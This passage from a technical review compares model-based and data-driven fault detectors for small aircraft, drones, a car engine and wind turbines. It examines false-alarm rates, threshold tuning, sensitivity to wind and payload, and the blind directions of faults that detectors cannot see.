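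The detectors differed most clearly in their output. The filter gave the size of the offset, which a reconfigurable controller could use. The anomaly score gave a quick warning of sudden faults. It also took much less work to build, because Freeman did not have to model the aircraft, its sensor noise or the errors in the model.

### Angle-of-attack readings on a research aircraft

Mersha and colleagues measured detection delays for both kinds of detector on angle-of-attack sensor faults, using flight data from ATTAS, a research aircraft. Both model-based detectors use an extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear equations by linearising them again around each new estimate. One tracks the sensor's bias and its gain, the factor by which the reading is too large or too small. The other monitors the filter's innovations, the differences between the measurements and the filter's predictions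 of them. One of the learned detectors uses an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that carries information forward from earlier samples. Its residual is the network's prediction error.

The bias-and-gain detector caught ramp faults in 0.18 seconds and the innovation detector in 0.2 seconds, while the learned detectors took 0.4 seconds. Both model-based detectors had false-positive rates near zero on fault-free data. The learned detectors, particularly the LSTM, did better with noisier sensor data, and Mersha and colleagues also report a lower false-positive rate for them.

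The lower false-positive rate may explain the longer delay. If a ramp makes the residual grow at a rate *s*, the residual reaches a threshold *h* after roughly

*t* = *h* / *s*

Doubling the threshold therefore doubles the delay, even if the detector's predictions stay the same. With Gaussian noise, raising a threshold from 2.5 to 5 standard deviations would also cut false alarms per sample by a factor of more than 20,000. The difference between delays of 0.4 and 0.2 seconds could come entirely from doubling the threshold. To rule this out, someone would have to set all the thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate and measure the delays again.

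Even a false-positive rate near zero could mean many false alarms an hour if it is a rate per sample.

The extra 0.2 seconds would matter little for a slow drift. At 1° per second, the sensor's reading would be 0.2° further off when the learned detector declared the fault. For a small drone with cheap sensors, the result with noisy data may be more relevant than the delay, although that result comes from a different aircraft.

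### Two simulated aircraft with opposite results

In simulation, researchers can test many more faults than they could safely fly. Samy, Postlethwaite and Gu, in *A comparative study of NN- and EKF-based SFDA schemes*, compared a neural network with an extended Kalman filter on a nonlinear model of an unmanned aircraft. Both schemes were meant to detect a faulty sensor and replace its reading with an estimate. The researchers examined computing time, different types of fault and the effect of poorly modelled dynamics. An earlier version of the comparison, *Detection and accommodation of sensor faults in UAVs*, dates from 2010.

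The network performed better. In 112 test conditions it missed one fault and gave no false alarms, and its estimates were off by 0.31° per second on average. Even if every condition contained a fault and all were independent, one miss in 112 would still be consistent with a miss probability of up to about 4%.

In *Design and Analysis of Robust Fault Diagnosis Schemes* (2008), Benini, Bonfè and colleagues found a small advantage for model-based detectors on a simulated Piper PA-30, a light twin-engined aircraft. The simulation included turbulence, gusts and realistic sensor errors. The faults were in the sensors that measure the positions of the elevator, aileron, rudder and throttle, so the controls still worked.

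Benini and colleagues tested three model-based schemes and one data-driven scheme. The polynomial method is a parity check designed to cancel the effect of wind. The nonlinear geometric method transforms the equations of a simplified nonlinear model so that each residual responds to only one fault. The unknown-input Kalman filters remove the effects of wind and of one sensor from each residual. The data-driven scheme is a bank of four neural networks trained on normal operation to predict the aircraft's outputs.

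They designed all four schemes for a steady turn at 50 metres per second, then tested them on a circuit of two straight legs and two turns. For each scheme they set the threshold at a multiple of the residual's normal standard deviation, from 4 for the polynomial method to 12 for the geometric one, with 5 for the networks. They then repeated the tests in 1,000 random simulations. The last three columns of the table average their results over the four sensors.

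| Detector | Smallest aileron-sensor error detected on the circuit | False alarms per 1,000 cases | Misses per 1,000 cases | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial method | 5° | 2.0 | 2.3 | 26.3 s |
| Nonlinear geometric method | 3° | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 s |
| Unknown-input Kalman filters | 5° | 2.5 | 2.8 | 26.5 s |
| Neural networks | 4° | 4.0 | 3.8 | 30.8 s |

The networks were the slowest for every sensor, by 1 to 5 seconds. They also had more false alarms and misses, but only by one or two per 1,000 cases, which could be chance. Because the false-alarm rates are so close, the delays are easier to compare here than in the ATTAS tests. A higher threshold cannot explain the networks' longer delays, because it would have reduced their false alarms, and they had slightly more.

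There are still two reasons to doubt the ranking. First, Benini and colleagues do not give the fault sizes for the repeated simulations. If they tested each scheme on the smallest aileron-sensor error it could detect, they used 4° for the networks, an easier 5° for the polynomial method and a harder 3° for the geometric method. Second, they describe random changes of 10% to the parameters of the polynomial and geometric schemes, but give no such figure for the networks or the Kalman filters. The easier fault would have favoured the polynomial method over the networks, while the parameter changes would have put it at a disadvantage, so correcting for both could widen or narrow the gap between the two. Both differences would have favoured the networks over the geometric method.

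The opposite results from the two simulations are not surprising, because researchers decide how much the model-based detector's equations differ from the simulator's. A network trained on the simulator's output can learn effects that the designer of the model-based detector left out. If the designer uses nearly the same equations as the simulator, the model-based detector has the advantage. Nobody controls how much those equations differ from the behaviour of a real aircraft, so the detector that does better in simulation may not do better in flight.

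### A car engine at idle

In *Comparison of Model-based Vs. Data-driven Methods for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2016), Yang and Rizzoni compared the two kinds on an experimentally validated simulation of a car engine. A controller keeps the engine idling at 800 revolutions per minute by adjusting an air valve. In one fault, the valve opened 5% further than commanded. The controller compensated by commanding a smaller opening, so the engine speed hardly changed. In the other, a pressure sensor in the air intake read 8% high. Two normal changes complicated detection: friction fell as the engine warmed up, and an extra load, like that of an air-conditioning compressor, switched on and off.

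The model-based detector handled these disturbances with an unknown-input observer, which estimated the combined extra load and friction. A second observer used this estimate to predict speed and pressure, and the differences between the predicted and measured values were the two residuals. For each residual, a cumulative-sum test added up the evidence for a fault, sample by sample, until the sum reached a threshold.

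The data-driven detector used only the valve command and the measured pressure. It averaged each over half a second and combined the two averages into one number with linear discriminant analysis, which weights them to best separate the healthy and faulty classes. Cumulative-sum tests then detected and identified faults. The weighting helps because extra load raises both the valve command and the pressure, while a fault changes the relation between them.

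Yang and Rizzoni used the same 1,000 two-minute simulations to set the thresholds of both detectors, then tested the detectors on another 1,000. They counted a detection if it came within 5 seconds.

| Fault | Detector | Faults detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air valve | Model-based | 100% | 4.6% |
| Air valve | Data-driven | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Pressure sensor | Model-based | 100% | 0% |
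| Pressure sensor | Data-driven | 99.04% | 0% |

These figures come from the paper's text. Its summary table prints the data-driven results under both methods, which looks like a copying error.

If the percentages for the valve are per simulation, the model-based detector would give a false alarm at least once every 43 minutes of idling, and the data-driven one at least once every four hours or so. Neither would be acceptable for triggering a warning light without further confirmation. Yang and Rizzoni chose the thresholds that minimised the average of the miss and false-alarm rates, which gives the two rates equal weight even though healthy operation is far more common than faults.

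The two detectors were tuned more equally than those in the other studies, but they had different information. The data-driven detector learned from 3,200 labelled simulations covering healthy operation, each fault alone and both faults together, with the same fault sizes as in the tests. The model-based detector used a linearised model that treated the intake temperature as constant, although it varied in the simulator. Its designers also used known faults to set its thresholds, but it did not have to learn the faults' effects from examples. A test with other fault sizes would show how much the data-driven detector depended on having trained on the same sizes.

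Before building a detector, Yang and Rizzoni used the model's equations to check which faults the available sensors could distinguish, and found that the command and two measurements were enough. With a data-driven method, an engineer usually has to collect data and try several designs to find this out. The error rates do not include this advantage of the model. Yang and Rizzoni also tried two other data-driven techniques, but neither did better.

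### Contests with hidden test data

Contests can give every team the same information. *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) describes one that used a Volvo engine on a test bench. Six teams took part in 2024. Each received four hours of recordings, from one run without faults and seven with faults, and a 94-equation model without the values of its constants. The faults were a leak in the air intake and errors in three sensors.

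The organisers released the 8.5 hours of test recordings only after the contest, so teams could not adjust their thresholds to them. They also could not memorise every fault size, because many faults in the test recordings differed in size from those in the training recordings. Some also differed in direction. For example, the training data contained airflow readings that were too high but none that were too low.

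A 2025 contest on the same engine shows why testing on hidden data matters. *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*, by Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, describes the winning entry, which detected faults with an autoencoder trained on healthy data. Its detection rate was 87% on the supplied recordings, with no false alarms. On a hidden recording of a new driving cycle, the rate rose to 100%, but the autoencoder gave many false alarms.

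The supplied recordings contained too little healthy operation to give a good estimate of the false alarm rate. Apart from the two healthy runs used for training, the only healthy operation was the first two minutes of each of 23 faulty runs, about 46 minutes in total. A detector that raised no false alarms in that time could still have a true rate of nearly four an hour.

The 100% detection rate on the new cycle is also less impressive than it looks, because once the detector declared a fault, it kept the alarm on until the end of the run. A false alarm before the fault would count as a detection once the fault began. The contest score averaged the detection rate, the fraction of healthy operation without false alarms, and the probability assigned to the correct fault. A detector could score well and still raise too many false alarms to be usable in a vehicle that stops after every alarm.

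### Making a comparison fair

An engineer choosing between two detectors can avoid most of these problems by matching their false-alarm rates first. The engineer should set both thresholds on the same fault-free flights, which neither designer has used, so that each detector allows, say, one false alarm in ten hours. The engineer can then compare misses and delays on the same faults, counting any detection after the vehicle's time limit as a miss.

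Both detectors should also receive the same signals, unless the aim is to compare complete products. Freeman's flight recordings would allow this, because he made them available as a benchmark. Another researcher could give the anomaly detector the aileron command and the roll and yaw rates, set a threshold for the filter's estimate, and run both on all 15 faulty flights. That would help separate the effect of using equations from the effect of having more inputs.

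Examples of faults are harder to share equally between the two methods, because a classifier needs them for training and a Kalman filter does not. If the engineer supplies examples, the test should also include sizes and kinds of fault that were not among them, with separate results for the faults that were in the examples and those that were not.

It is hard to prove that two methods were tuned equally well. Researchers have more reason to refine a method they introduce than the ones they compare it with. Mersha et al. and Benini et al. both introduced model-based detectors and found them faster than the learned ones. Their results could still be correct, but a test by someone with no stake in either method would be more convincing.

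The choice of flights matters as much as their number. Huang and colleagues note that researchers often test model-based and hybrid detectors only in simulation or in simple flight such as hovering, so the problem is not confined to learned detectors. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* provides a good method for small datasets. It compares several statistical and learned detectors on 18 real flights, testing on each flight in turn after training on the other 17, and reports confidence intervals. The same procedure would work for a model-based detector if the engineer estimated its constants, noise levels and threshold from the 17 training flights.

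When both detectors are run on the same faults, a few faults can be enough to show which is faster. If the two are equally fast, the chance that one is faster than the other on all six of six independent faults is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Showing a difference in missed detections takes far more testing. If one detector misses 1% of faults and the other 2%, independently of each other, an engineer would need about 2,300 faults for an 80% chance of finding that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

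None of the five studies that tested both kinds meets all these conditions:

| Study | Better result | Information | Tuning | False-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman, small aircraft in flight | No ranking on speed; model-based for estimating the fault | Unequal: four signals against the roll-angle error alone | Unequal: only the anomaly score had a threshold | Unknown: one short healthy flight plotted |
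| Mersha and colleagues, recorded flight data | Model-based on ramps; learned with noisy sensors | Unclear | Unclear; the model-based methods were the new ones | Apparently unequal: lower for the learned detectors |
| Samy and colleagues, simulated aircraft | Learned | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; none for the network in 112 conditions |
| Benini and colleagues, simulated aircraft | Model-based, by a few seconds | Similar recordings, but the model-based schemes also used equations for the wind | Separate threshold for each scheme | Close: 0.1–0.4% against 0.3–0.5% |
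| Yang and Rizzoni, simulated engine | Data-driven on false alarms; nearly equal on detection | Unequal: equations against 3,200 labelled simulations | Equal: same simulations and same criterion | Unequal for the valve: 4.6% against 0.8% |

This evidence doesn't justify choosing either kind of detector for its speed or accuracy alone. The two tests on real flight data each cover only one type of component, and the simulations give conflicting results. An engineer with a good model and few recordings has reason to start with a model-based detector, and one with many recordings but no trustworthy model has reason to start with a learned one. In both cases, the engineer still needs to test the detector on the vehicle itself, at a false-alarm rate the operator can accept.

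## Errors caused by wind, noise and changed conditions

A detector describes a healthy vehicle most accurately in the conditions it was built for. At a different airspeed, with a different payload or in rougher air, a healthy vehicle can produce a large residual, and a faulty vehicle can produce a small one if the change in conditions cancels the effect of the fault.

### A model fixed at one airspeed

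The Vireo's roll-rate detector uses equations for 15.4 metres per second, but the aircraft flies at anything from 12 to 20. At the design speed, 1° of aileron produces a roll rate of 17.8° per second. The aileron's turning effect grows with the square of the airspeed, while the damping that resists the roll grows only in proportion to it. The roll rate per degree of aileron therefore grows roughly in proportion to airspeed, and at 20 metres per second it is

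17.8 × 20 / 15.4 = 23.1° per second

With 5° of aileron, the aircraft rolls at about 116° per second, but the model predicts 89° per second. The residual of 27° per second is more than twice the threshold of 12.5° per second, even though the aircraft has no fault. An aileron angle of 2.4° would be enough to reach the threshold.

The same error can also hide a fault. At 20 metres per second, an aileron that had lost 23% of its effect would roll the aircraft exactly as the fixed model predicts, so the residual would be zero.

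This calculation leaves out sideslip, yaw, the servo and the control system's delay, and assumes the aileron stays at 5° until the roll rate settles. The autopilot would not hold 5° for long, because the aircraft would be on its side in less than a second. Rolling into a turn takes a brief aileron deflection, so the smoothing filter makes a large difference.

The filter spreads a short burst over about a second, so the peak of the smoothed residual depends mainly on the total error in the predicted change of bank angle. At 20 metres per second, the model underestimates every roll by 23%. For a quick roll into a 35° bank, the error is 8° and the smoothed residual peaks at roughly 8° per second, below the threshold. For a quick roll from 35° left to 35° right, it peaks at about 15° per second and causes a false alarm. Both peak values depend on the assumption that the filter's stated bandwidth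 is its half-power frequency. The smoothing also slows the detection of real faults.

Other modelling errors add to this one. In the healthy flight that Venkataraman used to set the threshold, the measured roll rate peaked about 17% above the prediction. An airspeed of 18 metres per second would explain that difference, but so would other model errors.

The detector with one residual per elevon adjusts to the measured airspeed. Venkataraman and colleagues built it from models at 20 airspeeds and allowed for airspeed changes of up to 8 metres per second each second. They then simulated a sudden 10° aileron movement, using the model error that was worst for each design. At 20 metres per second, the estimates from the fixed-speed designs overshot or wavered, while the design that allowed for both airspeed and model error behaved much as it did at 15.8 metres per second. But the detector depends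 on the airspeed probe, so if a blocked probe read 15.4 metres per second at a true speed of 20, the detector would have the same error as a fixed-speed model.

### Gusts, payload and uncertain parameters

According to the roll equation, a steady sideways airflow of 1 metre per second would roll the Vireo at about 20° per second. But the aircraft turns into the airflow, and in the linear model the sideways speed drops to zero in about 0.4 seconds, so the residual after smoothing is at most about 4° per second. A sudden gust would have to exceed about 3 metres per second to cause a false alarm by itself.

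A steady wind carries an aeroplane along and has little effect on its roll residual. A multicopter holding its position over the ground must lean into the wind and change its rotor speeds for as long as the wind blows, so its detector has to allow for steady wind as well as gusts.

An off-centre payload is harder to distinguish from a fault. If the autopilot needs 1° of aileron to keep the wings level, the parity check based on the roll equation gives the same residual as it would for an aileron sitting 1° from its commanded position. The engineer can measure this offset just after take-off and subtract it, but the detector would then miss any aileron bias already present at take-off.

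An uncertain parameter causes correlated errors, so treating it as extra noise, as engineers sometimes do, is misleading. *Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (Martín Gómez, Greś and colleagues, 2026) explains this using simulated floating wind turbines instead of vehicles. A wrong aerodynamic coefficient enters the calculation at every time step, so averaging more samples does not remove the errors it causes. The researchers described the plausible coefficients with a probability distribution and calculated how that uncertainty affects the observer and its residual.

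One wind turbine fault detector was designed mainly to limit false alarms while using a simple turbine model. In a test with a mean wind of 13 metres per second, its false-alarm rate was about 0.08%, but it missed three of nine faults. Allowing for uncertainty prevented most false alarms but could not make up for the information missing from the model.

### Testing predicted false-alarm rates in flight

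Even with a good model, a predicted false-alarm rate depends on the assumed distribution of the noise. *Certification Analysis for a Model-Based UAV Fault Detection System* (Hu and Seiler, 2014) tested such a prediction on an Ultra Stick 25e, a 1.9 kg model aircraft. The aircraft flew a series of banking manoeuvres six times without faults and three times with simulated faults in the aileron and the roll-rate sensor. The residual was the difference between the measured roll rate and the rate a model predicted from the bank-angle commands. In the flights with faults, a sensor error of 80° per second appeared in the residual at once, but only the fault-free flights could test the false-alarm prediction.

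Hu and Seiler used six healthy recordings, each lasting 20 seconds at 50 samples a second. They fitted a model of correlated Gaussian noise to one recording and tested it on the other five. They split the test recordings into groups of five samples and kept every second group to reduce correlation, which left 500 groups. They then counted the groups in which the residual crossed a given threshold, so the smallest nonzero rate they could measure was 1 in 500.

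For thresholds up to about 0.5 radians per second (29° per second), the false-alarm rate stayed within the predicted bound. At higher thresholds, false alarms were more frequent than predicted because the residual had heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution. The fitted noise model implies a standard deviation of about 0.19 radians per second, so the prediction began to fail at only 2.7 standard deviations. The 100 seconds of flight data were too short to test the prediction near the 5.8 standard deviations needed for one false alarm per 1,000 hours.

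Hu and Seiler suspected the banking manoeuvres, which may have made the noise vary in strength, and planned flights closer to level to check. Such changes can greatly increase the false-alarm rate. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold in calm flight for one false alarm per 1,000 hours. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles during 5% of the flying time, about 32 samples an hour will cross the threshold.

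There is also a problem with the mathematics. Let *Q*₁ be the probability that one healthy sample stays below the threshold, and *Q*₂ the probability that two neighbouring samples both do. Hu and Seiler's bound on the probability of a false alarm in *N* samples was

*P*(*N*) ≤ 1 − *Q*₂(*Q*₂/*Q*₁)^(*N*−2)

The bound came from a proof for stationary Gaussian residuals in Hu and Seiler (2013), *Probability Bounds for False Alarm Analysis of Fault Detection Systems*. An author's note added to the 2014 paper reports a flaw in that proof. The bound does not hold for every Gaussian process, though it does hold under a stricter condition on the correlations. The authors had not shown that the flight residuals meet this condition.

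A weaker bound is always valid for a residual whose statistics do not change over time:

*P*(*N*) ≤ 1 + (*N* − 2)*Q*₁ − (*N* − 1)*Q*₂

Any false alarm begins either in the first sample, with probability 1 − *Q*₁, or just after a sample below the threshold, with probability *Q*₁ − *Q*₂ at each of the remaining *N* − 1 samples. Adding these probabilities gives the formula. When false alarms are rare, the two bounds are almost equal, so the flaw probably matters less in practice than the heavy tails. If an engineer calculates *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ from a Gaussian distribution that doesn't fit, either formula gives the wrong answer.

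### Learned detectors in new conditions

A learned detector usually has no airspeed or mass term that an engineer can correct, because its training flights fix those conditions implicitly. Torre and colleagues tested how payload affects their propeller-damage classifier by adding 1 kg to a quadcopter weighing about 2.1 kg. Thrust is roughly proportional to the square of rotor speed, so the rotors had to turn about 22% faster to hover. That would move the main vibration peak from 57 Hz to about 70 Hz, two or three of the classifier's frequency bands higher.

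Without any adjustment, the classifier missed 9.4% of the windows recorded with a damaged propeller. After the researchers scaled the frequency bands to match the new rotor speed, it missed 3.3%. The scaling requires only either the drone's weight and bench data for its motors or a short flight without faults.

They also flew with a leaking bottle that held 0.8 kg of water at the start and was empty by the end. Accuracy was 99.6% without scaling and 99.8% with it. The flight lasted about 40 seconds, and the load was heavy for only part of it.

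When the researchers trained the classifier on one quadcopter and used it without adjustment on a larger one, most of its errors were instead false alarms. Its failure on a hexacopter may have a different cause. Damage to one of six propellers produced a weaker vibration peak than damage to one of four, and scaling the frequencies cannot correct for this difference.

| Change from the training flights | Healthy windows falsely flagged | Damaged windows missed |
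|---|---|---|
| Different day and wind | 0 of 228 | 0 of 228 |
| 1 kg payload, no scaling | Under 1% | 9.4% |
| 1 kg payload, with scaling | Under 1% | 3.3% |
| Larger quadcopter, with scaling | 3 of 228 | 1 of 228 |

The false-alarm figures for the payload are estimates from the reported accuracy and flight times. Each row is based on only one healthy and one damaged flight, so it shows little about how much results vary between flights.

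Moving the larger quadcopter's battery backwards reduced the share of time windows with damage that were detected, from 99.6% to 97.0%. Torre and colleagues list no undamaged flight with the battery moved, so the test cannot show whether an unbalanced drone causes false alarms.

Detecting slight damage can be difficult even on a new flight of the same aircraft. The table shows how many healthy windows the detectors in *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* flagged on hexacopter flights that were not in their training data. The thresholds were low enough to catch 80% or 90% of the damaged windows.

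| Detector | False alarms at 80% detection | False alarms at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio test with smoothing | 20.4% | 46.0% |
| Autoencoder | 41.9% | 75.2% |
| Distance from healthy average | 55.1% | 72.1% |
| Autoencoder with memory (LSTM) | 71.3% | 85.5% |

Even the best detector would wrongly flag about 1,100 windows an hour at 80% detection. The paper describes that rate as acceptable for a monitoring system in which misses are worse than false alarms, but it would make the detector useless for releasing a parachute. Elsewhere the paper reports that the same detector catches 81% of the slighter damage and 93% of the more severe damage at a 5% false-alarm rate. Those figures don't fit the table, so an engineer would be safer planning with the table's higher false-alarm rates.

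A cumulative-sum detector raised an alarm on all six healthy flights. The paper attributes these false alarms to the lack of a reset. Differences between flights may also contribute. If the average healthy score on a new flight is even slightly above the allowance set in training, the sum keeps growing until it crosses any threshold.

An average over many flights can hide such differences. On UAV-SEAD, Wei and colleagues found that mechanical and electrical failures were among the harder anomalies to detect, and that their detection results varied more between flights.

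Sensors also change with age. A network trained with a new sensor may not work once the sensor is worn, even though Mersha and colleagues' learned detectors handled noisy readings better than their filters did. Slow drift is especially awkward because it eventually becomes a fault itself, and the engineer has to decide how much drift counts as one.

Repeating the same flights with and without wind helps to separate the effect of wind from that of manoeuvres. In *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), an undamaged quadcopter flew the same circle at 1.5 metres per second ten times without wind and five times with it, and repeated a small rectangle in the same way. Adding flights with a damaged quadcopter in both conditions would let an engineer measure false alarms and missed faults separately for each condition.

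### Thresholds that change during flight

An adaptive threshold rises when the engineer expects the model to be less accurate. For the Vireo's roll-rate detector, a simple version would be

*T* = 5 + 0.3|*p̂*|

where *p̂* is the predicted roll rate in degrees per second, smoothed in the same way as the residual. The factor of 0.3 covers the error of the fixed-speed model at 20 metres per second, and the 5 is an illustrative allowance for noise and gusts. In level flight, the threshold would fall from 12.5° to 5° per second. With a predicted roll of 89° per second, it would rise to about 32°, enough to prevent the false alarm in the earlier example.

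If a jammed elevon kept the aircraft from rolling at all, the residual would equal the predicted roll rate and cross the threshold when it reached about 7° per second. But at the design speed, an aileron that lost 20% of its effect would never trigger an alarm, however far it moved, because the threshold would rise faster than the residual.

Mardt and Thielecke (2021), in *Robust Model-Based Fault Detection Using Monte-Carlo Methods and Highest Density Regions*, calculate the allowance from the uncertainties in the parameters and measurements. Their method draws many plausible values for each, calculates a residual for each combination, and finds the region that contains the most probable residuals, for example the most probable 95%. The detector declares a fault if that region does not include zero. The method works with nonlinear equations and unusual distributions, but it applies only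 to steady conditions and needs many calculations for each check. They tried it on a model of a cooling system for an unmanned aircraft.

The engineer enters uncertainty ranges, which cause missed faults if they are too wide and false alarms if they are too narrow. Mardt and Thielecke also warn that parameters change as a system ages, so an engineer may have to measure them again.

Knowing which frequency ranges a fault occupies can also help. In *Robust Multivariate Detection and Estimation with Fault Frequency Content Information*, Dong, Pan and colleagues (2023) design a filter that uses this information, with a threshold rule intended to guarantee both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. The method requires a linear model that does not change over time, so an aircraft that changes speed would need more than one filter design.

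### Designing for the worst case

Another approach is to set one threshold high enough for every plausible version of the vehicle. Hu and Seiler (2014), in *Worst-Case False Alarm Analysis of Fault Detection Systems*, describe the healthy aircraft as a set of models around a nominal one and look for the model whose residual has the largest variance. For Gaussian noise and a fixed threshold, that model has the highest false-alarm probability per sample.

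The paper's example is a roll-rate monitor running at 100 samples a second, with slow gusts and an uncertainty of 10% in the aircraft's response. For every model in the set, the bound on the probability of a false alarm in an hour was below two in a million. The paper uses both the flawed bound and a simpler, valid one, 1 − (1 − *P*)^*N*, which also stayed below that level.

However, the analysis covers only steady flight, with no manoeuvre commands. The Vireo example shows that an error in the aircraft's response matters most when the autopilot commands a large roll, so this "worst case" leaves out the conditions most likely to cause a false alarm.

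Designing for the worst case also slows detection. The threshold of 5.83 standard deviations is meant to give one false alarm per 1,000 hours. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, false alarms become about 21 times as frequent, or one every 48 hours. Raising the threshold by 10% restores the intended rate. But on an aircraft with the assumed noise level, the average time to detect a fault that shifts the residual by two standard deviations would then rise from five minutes to over an hour. For a shift of four standard deviations, it would rise from 0.6 to 2.5 seconds.

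### Wider training data and shift detectors

The most direct remedy for a learned detector is to train it on more of the conditions it will meet. The number of training flights needed grows quickly as conditions are added. Three airspeeds, three payloads and three wind strengths make 27 combinations, before any repeats or faults. Wider training data can also make a detector less sensitive, because if it is not given the payload, it has to accept as healthy any behaviour that is normal for at least one payload.

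Giving the detector information about the conditions reduces this problem. Huang and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which adding the control signals as inputs made rotor faults easier to distinguish at all levels of turbulence. In other simulations, the coefficients of the learned model varied with forward speed, weight and turbulence, much as the Vireo's equations can vary with airspeed. The operator then has to measure or estimate those conditions in flight, and errors in these values cause errors in the detector's results.

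A shift detector warns when incoming data no longer resemble the training data. It can compare a recent batch of measurements with a stored sample of training measurements, using a statistical distance such as the maximum mean discrepancy. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) evaluates such tools on drone and satellite images, considering both whether they detect a shift and how long they take. A larger batch gives a more reliable comparison but takes longer to collect, so a vehicle may fly for some time with an unreliable fault detector before the warning comes.

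A broken part also makes the measurements differ from the training data, so a shift in the vibration or roll-rate data alone does not show whether the cause is new weather or a fault missing from the training data. If the operator switches off the fault detector whenever the shift detector gives a warning, a real fault could lead the operator to switch it off. One way to reduce this risk is to monitor quantities that the faults of interest hardly affect, such as air temperature or the payload's weight before take-off.

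## Detecting faults that nobody foresaw

A common argument for learned detectors is that engineers can write equations only for the faults they have thought of, while a detector trained on healthy flights will react to anything out of the ordinary. Kabaoglu and Sariel write that a model may not cover every possible anomaly, but that it is also hard to collect enough data to represent everything a vehicle can do.

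A plain residual is calculated from equations for the healthy vehicle, so it doesn't require a list of faults, whereas a classifier trained on labelled faults does. How well either method detects an unforeseen fault depends on what is new about it. The fault may be a listed one of a new size, a new kind of fault in a monitored component, or a fault in a component that nobody monitors. Several faults may also occur at once.

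### New sizes, new kinds and unmonitored parts

Equations work well for fault sizes that engineers haven't seen before. In the Vireo's roll equation, an aileron error of 10° changes the roll rate twice as much as an error of 5°, so an engineer can predict the effect of the larger error without having seen it. A classifier follows such a rule only if it learned it in training. Sarker and colleagues trained their network on propeller breakages of up to 20%, and it is unknown what the network would report for 30%. A fault in a new direction can be harder for a classifier to detect than one of a new size. If every faulty airflow sensor in the training data reads too high, a classifier may learn that high readings are the sign of a fault and miss a sensor that reads too low.

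A new kind of fault in a monitored component usually still disturbs the residual, but the detector's filter and threshold may prevent it from being declared. The Vireo's roll-rate detector was built for stuck elevons. If an elevon instead shook by 5° either way at 1.5 Hz, the aircraft would rock at up to 34° per second, according to the roll equation. Assuming the smoothing filter's stated bandwidth is its half-power frequency, the filter would reduce this to about 7° per second or less. That is below the threshold of 12.5° per second, so the detector would not declare the fault.

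Whether a detector is model-based or data-driven makes little difference when a fault occurs in a component it doesn't monitor. A detector that receives only roll commands and roll rates can detect a failing camera only if the fault also disturbs the vehicle's roll, whether the detector uses equations or a neural network.

Simultaneous faults can cancel each other's effects on a residual. If both of the Vireo's elevons sit 5° above their commanded angles, the difference between them is unchanged, so the aircraft doesn't roll and the roll-rate residual stays at zero. Their average angle has changed by 5°, so the nose pitches up. The detector with one residual per elevon also uses the pitch rate, so it would register both errors.

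### Blind directions

The parity equations give an exact condition for when a fault is invisible. Over a window of measurements *Y* and commands *U*, with noise left out,

*Y* − *TU* = *Ox*₀ + *Dd* + *Sf*

Here *x*₀ is the unknown starting state, and *d* and *f* now list the disturbances and faults at every moment in the window. The matrices *O*, *D* and *S* describe the effect of each on the measurements. The engineer multiplies both sides by a matrix *W* that removes the state and the disturbances, so that *WO* = 0 and *WD* = 0. This leaves the residual

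*r* = *WSf*

The residual is zero for any fault that satisfies

*Sf* = *Ox* + *Dd*

for some state *x* and some disturbance *d*. In other words, a fault is invisible if a healthy vehicle in another state or in different weather would produce the same measurements. Engineers call these the detector's blind directions.

Cancelling a disturbance also hides any fault with the same effect, and makes faults with nearly the same effect harder to detect. With the unknown-input observer that cancels sideways gusts on the Vireo, an aileron error of 2° initially looks as small as a 0.25° error did without the observer.

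The condition does not depend on how the detector works, so it limits learned detectors too. If a fault and a gust produce identical measurements, no calculation on those measurements can separate them with certainty. A learned detector can at best estimate which is more likely, for example because such a gust is rare in its training flights. An engineer can give a model-based detector the same knowledge by limiting how large or fast the disturbance may be. Without such knowledge, the vehicle needs another sensor or a manoeuvre that makes the fault and the gust produce different measurements.

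### A slowly blocking airspeed probe

An airspeed probe that gradually blocks can hide behind the wind. Raab and Fezans, in *Measuring the Angle of Attack*, start from the relation on which such checks depend: an aircraft's velocity through the air is its velocity over the ground minus the wind's. In straight flight into a headwind *w*, with a probe error *b*, the airspeed reading *a* and the ground speed *g* therefore satisfy

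*a* − *g* = *w* + *b*

Only the sum of the headwind and the probe error can be measured.

Suppose a small aircraft is flying at an airspeed of 20 metres per second into a headwind of 5, so its ground speed is 15. Dirt begins to block the airspeed probe, and its reading falls a further 0.02 metres per second below the true airspeed every second. The autopilot keeps the reading at 20 by flying faster. After 100 seconds the reading is 2 metres per second too low, so the true airspeed is 22 and the ground speed is 17. The difference between the reading and the ground speed has fallen from 5 to 3, exactly as it would if the headwind had dropped to 3.

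A filter that estimates the wind, *ŵ*, adjusts it according to

d*ŵ*/d*t* = *L*(*a* − *g* − *ŵ*)

The residual is the expression in brackets. If the probe error grows at a steady rate *s*, the residual settles at *s*/*L*. With an *s* of 0.02 metres per second squared and an *L* of 0.1 per second, which lets the estimate follow a change in wind in about 10 seconds, the residual settles at 0.2 metres per second. It would never reach a threshold of 1 metre per second, however large the error became. If the probe reading suddenly dropped by 2 metres per second, the residual would start at 2 metres per second and stay above the threshold for about 7 seconds.

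A smaller *L* would make the filter absorb the fault more slowly, but real changes in the wind would then cause false alarms. A probe that gradually read too high would be more dangerous than the one in the example, because it would make the autopilot slow the aircraft towards a stall. The filter would absorb that error just as easily.

Turning round separates the wind from the probe error, because the headwind becomes a tailwind while the error stays the same. Flying upwind, the reading minus the ground speed is 5 − 2 = 3. Flying downwind, it is −5 − 2 = −7. The average, −2, is the probe error, and half the difference between the two values, 5, is the wind. This works if the wind and the probe error hold steady during the turn. An aircraft on a rectangular circuit can make the comparison on every lap, but one inspecting a long pipeline may fly straight for an hour before it can do so.

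Engine power provides another check. At speeds where air resistance grows with the square of the airspeed, flying at 22 metres per second takes about a third more power than flying at 20. An engineer can put that relation into equations, or a network can learn it from flight data that include the throttle setting. A network trained only on airspeed and ground speed in varied winds could not distinguish the blocked probe from a change in the wind.

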